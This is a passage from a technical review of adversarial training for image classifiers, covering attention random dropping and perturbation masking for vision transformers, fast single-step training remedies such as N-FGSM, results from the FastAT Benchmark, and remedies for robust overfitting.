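*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu et al., 2022) introduces two methods for PGD training. Both apply only during attack generation and end after a warm-up period.

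The first, attention random dropping (ARD), changes the gradient. If A is an attention layer with input z, the gradient normally flows back through it as

$$\frac{\partial A}{\partial z} + 1$$

where the 1 comes from the shortcut around the layer. ARD replaces this with

$$u\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial z} + 1, \qquad u = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p\\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}$$

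A separate u applies to each attention layer. When u is 0, the attack ignores how attention would respond to the perturbation, although the layer still works normally in the forward pass. Following the paper's algorithm, a training step works like this:

1. Draw one value of u for every attention layer and keep these values for the whole attack.
2. Run PGD, using the altered gradient at each step.
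3. Update the weights on the finished adversarial examples with the ordinary, complete gradient.

ARD affects the weights only through the adversarial examples, whereas ordinary dropout changes the network's activations and so directly alters the output, the loss and the weight update. ARD also needs no rescaling by 1/(1 − p).

The second method, perturbation random masking (PRM), masks parts of the perturbation and leaves the underlying image intact, unlike patch dropping. At each PGD step, it randomly selects a new set of patches making up a fraction k of the total, resets their perturbation to zero, computes the gradient at the resulting image, and then takes a normal PGD step on every patch.

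Both p and k fall linearly from 1 to 0 over the first n_w epochs, after which training is ordinary PGD training. The schedule looks like the one in SADS, but SADS uses its schedule to keep a weak attack effective, while Mo and colleagues use theirs to weaken a strong attack early in training.

The equations show that the early attack is weak. When k = 1, PRM resets the entire perturbation before every step, so ten PGD steps of 2/255 leave a perturbation of only 2/255. When k = 0.5 and the gradient signs stay the same, the average perturbation after ten steps is 3.75/255, less than half the budget of 8/255.

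ARD can remove the attack completely. In a transformer that classifies from a class token, the image patches influence the prediction only through attention. If u = 0 in all 12 attention layers, the gradient with respect to the image is zero and PGD cannot move from its random start. This would happen in 54% of batches at p = 0.95, 28% at p = 0.9 and 7% at p = 0.8.

The paper's pseudocode for ARD draws u from a Bernoulli distribution with parameter p, which normally means that u equals 1 with probability p. Implemented literally, the pseudocode would block every attention gradient for the rest of training once p reached zero, so implementations should use the definition of u above instead.

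### How much the warm-up helps

Mo and colleagues trained pre-trained transformers on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs, with a budget of 8/255. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for eight of their ten models:

| Model | PGD training | With ARD | With PRM | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 46.37 | 47.12 | 47.22 | 47.33 |
| ViT-B | 49.06 | 49.65 | 50.01 | 50.03 |
| DeiT-Ti | 43.62 | 45.45 | 45.68 | 45.99 |
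| DeiT-S | 47.40 | 47.55 | 48.27 | 48.34 |
| ConViT-Ti | 29.65 | 45.63 | 43.60 | 45.42 |
| ConViT-B | 34.21 | 49.16 | 49.28 | 49.33 |
| Swin-S | 44.88 | 46.04 | 46.01 | 46.17 |
| Swin-B | 46.89 | 44.38 | 47.25 | 47.50 |

Most of the gain in robustness comes from PRM. It improved all ten models, and adding ARD to it gained at most 0.4 points more, except on ConViT-Ti. ARD alone made Swin-B 2.5 points less robust.

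The gains from using both were between 0.6 and 2.4 points, apart from the three ConViT models, which gained 15 points or more. Those models had probably underfit without a warm-up, since ConViT-B's clean accuracy rose from 61.5% to 85.8% with one. ViT-B may also have underfit on ImageNet, where Mo and colleagues trained it for only ten epochs. Its AutoAttack accuracy rose from 28.81% to 34.62% and its clean accuracy from 62.34% to 69.10%. Swin-B, which already trained well, gained only 0.7 points of robust accuracy.

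The smaller gains on CIFAR-10 are less certain because the paper gives no error bars and the comparison favours the new methods. Mo and colleagues chose n_w from 5, 10, 15 and 20 separately for every model and method. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points between runs, the best of four runs with equally good settings will beat a single run by about half a point on average.

However, tuning does not explain all of the improvement. Combining the warm-up with TRADES, always with ten warm-up epochs, still raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.8 points for DeiT-Ti and 0.6 for Swin-Ti. Every non-zero value of n_w tested, up to 25, improved robustness. When the two warm-ups were varied separately on Swin-S, a longer one helped with ARD but hurt with PRM. The paper uses 15 epochs for both.

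The paper does not compare PRM with the simplest alternative, gradually raising the perturbation budget. Debenedetti and colleagues use this kind of warm-up in their recipe. Since PRM mainly produces smaller perturbations early in training, a rising budget might work just as well without masking.

### Stochastic depth in current recipes

Training recipes for robust transformers on ImageNet often include stochastic depth. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) trains ViT-B/16 for 300 epochs with a base rate of 0.1 that increases linearly with depth, so later blocks are more likely to be skipped. This schedule varies the rate across layers, while SADS varies it over time.

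The large-scale recipe by Wang, Li and colleagues also uses stochastic depth when training on ImageNet. The software toolkit *EasyRobust* (2025) uses it for transformers, together with label smoothing and weight averaging, but its basic recipe for convolutional networks has no dropout. These recipes change many things at once, so their high robust accuracy does not show how much stochastic depth contributes.

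Stochastic depth is less common when fine-tuning pre-trained networks on small datasets. *S2O* (2026) uses nearly the same basic settings as Mo and colleagues, with 40 epochs of training, gradient clipping, and learning-rate cuts at epochs 36 and 38. The settings it lists include neither dropout nor stochastic depth.

*Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks* (Nayal, Mousatat and Rasheed, 2025) proposes choosing each layer's stochastic depth rate to limit how much the network can amplify a small change to its input. On CIFAR-10, a ViT-Tiny trained this way had 33.1% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 30.4% without stochastic depth and 26.0% with a standard linear increase in the rate to 0.1.

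There are several reasons not to rely on this result. The text describes the linear schedule as improving robustness, but the table shows that it reduces robustness. The formula for the new schedule gives a rate of 0.30 in the last layer, while the worked example gives 0.099. The derivation also swaps the probabilities of keeping and dropping a layer. Nayal and colleagues do not state whether they used adversarial training. If they did not, the baseline's 30.4% is surprisingly high, since the normally trained ViT-Small in *SORA* had 0% accuracy under PGD-10.

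### Adapting the convolutional advice

In a convolutional network, low accuracy on both training and held-out images often means too much dropout, but in a transformer, pre-training and gradient clipping are worth checking first. Without clipping, the ViT-B trained by Mo and colleagues had 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, because its gradients exploded early in training. Clipping made almost no difference to their convolutional networks. Training from random weights also left ViT-B underfitted, with robust accuracy of only about 30% on the training images.

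Batch normalisation is less of a concern in vision transformers. Standard transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales each token using its own current values and stores no averages. Switching dropout off therefore leaves no outdated statistics, so a period without dropout is not needed for that reason. Some variants contain batch normalisation, including XCiT, the architecture that Debenedetti and colleagues used most, so it is best to check which normalisation a model uses.

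The dropout rates from SADS are a risky starting point. Nobody appears to have tested that schedule on a transformer, and in ordinary training a fixed rate of just 0.1 lowered a small transformer's accuracy by six points. Stochastic depth with a rate that rises to 0.1 in the last block is a safer first choice for a long run on ImageNet. For a short fine-tuning run, starting without dropout makes sense.

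Data augmentation also affects how much dropout a network can tolerate. Debenedetti and colleagues found that removing heavy augmentation from the usual transformer recipe raised robust accuracy by 3.84 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, probably because adversarial training already makes the task hard enough. Mo and colleagues found that CutMix and Mixup, which blend images, helped, while RandAugment hurt. Augmentation should therefore be settled before tuning the dropout rate, because otherwise a network may seem to need less dropout when the real problem is the augmentation.

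Single-step training should start with several runs without dropping, since one stable run does not rule out a collapse in the next. If PGD-10 accuracy collapses, AGAT has the best evidence among the dropping methods, and any random patch dropping should end early enough that the last stage of training uses full images. For multi-step training, PRM with a warm-up of about ten epochs out of 40 is a reasonable choice, provided it is compared with a run that simply raises the perturbation budget over the same ten epochs.

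## Choosing between dropout and other remedies

Researchers have proposed many other remedies for overfitting in adversarial training and tested most of them more thoroughly than dropout. The choice of remedy depends on whether the overfitting is catastrophic or robust. A remedy for catastrophic overfitting has to keep the single-step attack effective. In robust overfitting the attack still works, so the remedy has to stop the network from fitting its training images too closely.

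### Changing the single-step attack

The simplest remedy for catastrophic overfitting is the random start that Wong and colleagues proposed. It adds uniform noise of up to ε to the image, then takes an FGSM step of 1.25ε and clips the total change to ε. This takes no extra gradient computation, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable ε on CIFAR-10 only from 6/255 to 9/255.

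N-FGSM, which de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Make Some Noise*, uses more noise and does not clip:

$$x' = x+\eta+\varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y)\big)$$

Each entry of η is a uniform random number between −2ε and 2ε, so after the FGSM step a pixel can be as far as 3ε from its original value. Clipping would undo much of the attack. For example, if the noise raises a pixel by 2ε, clipping leaves it ε above its original value whether the FGSM step goes up or down.

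N-FGSM is hard to reconcile with the idea that a random start works by making perturbations smaller. If the noise and the gradient signs are unrelated, the root-mean-square change per pixel is about 0.89ε with a random start, ε with plain FGSM and 1.53ε with N-FGSM, yet N-FGSM is the most stable of the three. The size of the attack step still matters. With noise of up to ε and no clipping, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.68% with a step of 1.25ε and zero with a step of 1.5ε. De Jorge and colleagues conclude that a larger step needs more noise, and they suggest that strong noise keeps the loss surface smooth enough for FGSM to work. Dropout also adds noise, but inside the network, and SADS removes it partway through training, whereas N-FGSM keeps its noise throughout and needs no schedule.

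Two other methods adapt the attack to each image. Mehouachi and Jabari blame catastrophic overfitting on full-size perturbations of images whose gradient is concentrated in a few pixels. They measure this concentration as

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i |g_i|\big)^2}{\sum_i g_i^2}$$

where g is the input gradient. The value is 1 if a single entry holds the whole gradient and 3,072 if all entries of a CIFAR-10 image are equally large. When it is low, their attack changes the pixels with small gradients less, instead of moving every pixel by ε.

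In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the perturbation budget between 4/255 and 12/255, giving smaller budgets to images that the network classified with low confidence. They found that large perturbations of these images were especially likely to cause a collapse. This fits Pan's observation that images with small margins tend to lose their robustness first.

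### Changing the loss or the weights

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. This directly discourages the sharp changes in the gradient that make FGSM fail. Minimizing the penalty requires differentiating the input gradient, which makes training about three times as slow as FGSM training.

Output-consistency methods penalise differences between the network's outputs on clean and adversarial images. NuAT, a method from 2021, puts these differences for a whole batch into a matrix and penalises its nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. For the same total squared change, this norm is smaller when the differences are concentrated in a few directions. The penalty therefore favours concentrated differences, whereas Pan describes it as discouraging them. For example, if the outputs for two images change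 by (3, 0) and (0, 4), the nuclear norm is 7, but if they change by (3, 0) and (4, 0), it is only 5. The penalty still makes sense as a way to keep clean and adversarial outputs close together.

Pan combines a nuclear-norm penalty with a penalty on the squared difference for each image, and applies the ordinary classification loss to the clean images. The weight reset returns the weights to their running average when validation robustness falls. It requires no extra gradient computation, but the penalties require three forward passes per batch instead of two.

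The reset only works if the averaged weights are still robust. With plain FGSM training, the reset gave 38.34% under AutoAttack, barely above the 37.28% without it. Timing also matters. In one run, resetting after an 8-point fall led to 50.61%, but waiting for a 10-point fall delayed the reset by one epoch, and the run ended at 7.94%. Pan also tried pulling the weights toward their average throughout training. A weak pull failed in one of five runs, and a pull 2.5 times as strong ruined training.

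The table compares training time on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM training and gives the budgets at which each method is known to work or fail:

| Remedy | Training time relative to FGSM | Limits on the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | About the same | 0% robust accuracy at 10/255 on CIFAR-10 |
| N-FGSM | About the same | Works up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where WideResNet-28-10 needs twice the usual noise |
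| Gradient alignment | 2.8 times | No collapse up to 32/255 on CIFAR-10 |
| NuAT | 1.5 times | Collapses at larger budgets with its default settings |
| Penalties with a weight reset | 1.9 times | Tested only at 8/255 |
| SADS | At most 1.2 times | Trained only at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 |

These limits depend on the network and dataset. On SVHN with WideResNet-28-10, de Jorge and colleagues could not find a competitive setting for gradient alignment at 6/255 or above. With the same network and dataset, N-FGSM needed different settings at 10/255 and 12/255.

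Combining remedies can help. GAT, another method that adds a penalty to single-step training, had 43.34% robust accuracy at 10/255 on CIFAR-10, and N-FGSM had 41.56%. Together they reached 44.97%. The combination also prevented the collapses seen with GAT and NuAT at larger budgets. Nobody appears to have tried N-FGSM with dropout.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because each uses its own training settings. The FastAT Benchmark, which Pan and Yao released in April 2026, trains more than twenty methods with the same settings. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each method trains a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs in batches of 128, with no extra data and a learning rate that rises and then falls. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, each method trains a close relative of ResNet-18. The benchmark selects the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy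 on held-out images.

The protocol also includes label smoothing and weight averaging. After each batch, weight averaging updates a second copy of the weights:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar\theta + 0.0005\,\theta$$

The influence of any batch's weights on this average halves in about 1,390 batches, or 3.6 epochs on CIFAR-10.

The first column of the table shows clean accuracy, and the other columns show accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Pan later obtained the weight-reset result using the same protocol.

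| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17 | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 | 14.87 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.66 | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 | 16.33 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 | 18.79 |
| Gradient alignment | 79.39 | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 | 17.87 |
| LIET | 80.68 | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 | 19.88 |
| NuAT | 80.98 | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 | 10.20 |
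| Penalties with a weight reset | 79.68 | 50.45 ± 0.20 | 27.15 | 20.47 |
| PGD | 85.35 | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 | 17.04 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 | 19.77 |

LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information during training, is the most dependable of the single-step methods in the original benchmark. It came within half a point of PGD training with weight averaging on all three datasets and took 37% as long on CIFAR-10. NuAT did slightly better on CIFAR-10 but failed badly on the harder datasets. N-FGSM was about two points behind LIET on CIFAR-10 but took three quarters as long to train. Gradient alignment was about as robust as N-FGSM but much slower, taking ten hours on Tiny-ImageNet, two hours longer than PGD training.

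Some single-step methods also need much more memory. FGSM-PGI, which uses information about earlier gradients to initialize each attack, reached 49.89% on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny-ImageNet it used 18.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 4.6 for plain FGSM.

Plain FGSM may still undergo catastrophic overfitting despite its 37.28%, because checkpoint selection can pick an epoch before the collapse and the averaged weights often remain robust for longer than the current ones. In 7 of 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from the benchmark, Pan found that the averaged weights never collapsed. In the other four, they collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later than the current weights.

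Pan's 50.45% nearly equals the 50.49% for PGD training with weight averaging, and took a little over half the time. The evidence for the reset itself is much weaker. Two of four runs collapsed without it, and the average was 29.1%. No runs collapsed with the reset enabled, but only one of the four used it. One of the two random seeds that had collapsed earlier survived even though no reset took place, so chance explains part of the improvement. Pan acknowledges that four successful runs are also compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

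None of the main runs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet used a reset, so the gains there came from the penalties. The penalties need tuning for each dataset, since the nuclear-norm strength that worked on CIFAR-10 gave only 11.2% on CIFAR-100. Pan is the first author of both LIET and the benchmark, which makes an independent replication especially valuable.

### Why SADS cannot be ranked against these scores

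The benchmark does not include SADS. Its results for random-start FGSM and N-FGSM can't be compared directly with SADS's 45.66% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under seven-step PGD, because the attacks, networks and training settings all differ.

Seven-step PGD is a much weaker test than AutoAttack, and the gap between them varies by method. LIET beat PGD training with weight averaging by 55.97% to 54.17% under PGD-50 but lost to it under AutoAttack. The SADS experiment also used WideResNet-28-10, a larger network than ResNet-18. Rice and colleagues put the advantage of a wide network in PGD training at about 3.5 points of robust accuracy. The weaker test and the larger network both favor SADS, but the benchmark's methods benefit from weight averaging and label smoothing, which SADS does not use, and there is no reliable way to add up these effects.

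A fair ranking of SADS requires training it under the benchmark's protocol. Testing it with AutoAttack on a ResNet-18 would not be enough to make the scores comparable. Zhao and colleagues used that attack and network to test N-FGSM and gradient alignment, but with a different training schedule. N-FGSM scored 44.54% and gradient alignment 43.92%, which is three to four points below the two methods' benchmark scores and in the opposite order.

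### Remedies for robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues tested several standard remedies for overfitting in PGD training on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 variant with perturbations of up to 8/255 and tuned each remedy separately. ℓ1 and ℓ2 regularisation penalise the absolute values and squares of the weights, respectively. Cutout hides a random square of each image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The last remedy in the table adds 500,000 images labelled by another network.

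| Remedy | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end | Clean error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with a validation set | 46.7% | 46.9% | 18.2% |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% | 15.9% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% | 15.7% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 16.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| Extra images | 40.2% | 47.1% | 23.0% |

The final figures for early stopping are for the checkpoint chosen on the validation set. The paper's appendix lists the final robust error for the ℓ2 penalty as 51.4%, but the 8.8-point increase printed next to it agrees with 55.2%.

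None of the other remedies beat early stopping when training ran to the end. The best checkpoints with the ℓ2 penalty and mixup were 0.3 to 0.4 points better, but this difference is too small to matter, especially since the best checkpoints were chosen using the test set. Only the extra images brought a large improvement, and only with early stopping, because robust error varied by almost ten points between epochs late in training.

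Rice and colleagues did not test dropout, and there may be no direct test of it in PGD training of convolutional networks. A limited search found no later study that trains the same network with and without dropout and measures robust overfitting.

The closest evidence is indirect and mostly discouraging. Cutout resembles dropout on the input, but it removes one block of pixels instead of scattered ones. The best version hid a 14-by-14-pixel square, up to 19% of the image. It reduced robust overfitting but didn't prevent it, and its best checkpoint was no better than early stopping alone. In the TRADES experiments by Dong and colleagues, dropout made little difference to memorisation. Dropout in the hidden layers late in training could still help, but these results give no good reason to expect a large benefit.

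Weight averaging has much stronger support. In the FastAT Benchmark, it raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 44.33% to 50.49% and lengthened training by only 1%, though clean accuracy fell by three points. AutoAttack accuracy also rose by 5.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

The gain on CIFAR-10 may be larger than most people should expect, because the version without averaging was weak. Its accuracy under PGD-10 was 48.35%, compared with 53.1% for the very similar early-stopped network in the table above. A lack of early stopping should not explain the gap, because the benchmark also selects checkpoints on held-out images. The benchmark's learning-rate schedule might explain it, since Rice and colleagues found that smoother schedules gave worse best checkpoints. With averaging, PGD-10 accuracy was 55.05%, about two points above the early-stopped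 network. Comparisons between studies are rough, but a well-tuned run may gain closer to two points from averaging.

Lin and colleagues instead act on the images that the network has over-memorised. After a warm-up period, they find images whose clean loss is below a threshold. One version of their method leaves these images out of the weight update until their loss rises above the threshold again. The other applies random changes to them and tries again if the loss is still too low. For PGD training on CIFAR-10, the warm-up lasts 100 of 200 epochs and ends at the first learning-rate cut, when robust overfitting usually begins.

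The published thresholds, 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and 4.0 for CIFAR-100, need checking before use. A clean loss of 4.0 means the network gives the correct class a probability of only 1.8%, close to the 1% expected from guessing. Taken literally, this threshold would exclude nearly every image the network had begun to learn.

It is also unclear which images cause the problem. *On robust overfitting* (2023) notes that the cause is images with a large adversarial loss in one explanation and images with a small one in another. It adds that the remedies proposed by then had reduced robust test error by only a few percent.

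### A decision procedure

The choice depends on which failure occurs, how much computation is available, the architecture and the perturbation budget:

1. If single-step training collapses and computation is limited, switch to N-FGSM. It takes no longer than plain FGSM.
2. If training at 8/255 can take about a third longer than FGSM, try LIET. Pan's penalties with a weight reset scored higher, but they take nearly twice as long as FGSM and need tuning for each dataset.
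3. If the budget is above 8/255, do not rely on a random start. Use N-FGSM and increase the noise if training still collapses. Gradient alignment is an alternative for small images, but for larger ones PGD training may be faster.
4. If there is enough computation for PGD training, use it with weight averaging.
5. If robustness on held-out images declines slowly, use early stopping and weight averaging, whatever the training attack. Extra images are the next thing to try.
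6. If the network is a vision transformer, settle pre-training, gradient clipping and augmentation first. The scores above come from convolutional networks and may not carry over.

Dropout is worth trying in single-step training of a convolutional network if N-FGSM still collapses, or if adding dropout layers is easier than changing the attack or the loss. The evidence for it on CIFAR-10 extends only to perturbations of 8/255. In PGD training, dropout is an experiment to run after trying early stopping and weight averaging, using a low dropout rate and keeping dropout on after the learning rate falls.

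The control for a single-step experiment is the same run with a dropout rate of zero and any label smoothing and weight averaging kept. The perturbation budget has to be large enough for the control to collapse, since otherwise dropout has no collapse to prevent. Even if dropout works, there is little reason to use it if N-FGSM without dropout does as well in the same setting.

The comparison should include the final unaveraged weights as well as the averaged ones, because averaging can hide a collapse. Averaged weights also need fresh batch-normalisation statistics. Pan found that an averaged network with outdated statistics did no better than chance, and recomputed the statistics from 4,096 training images before each measurement. Even ten runs without a collapse would be compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 26%.

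For PGD training, the control is PGD with weight averaging and early stopping but no dropout. Its AutoAttack accuracy in the benchmark had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. If dropout does not make the results more variable, the difference in mean accuracy between three runs with dropout and three without would have a standard error of about 0.12 points, so a gain of half a point would be clear evidence that dropout had helped.
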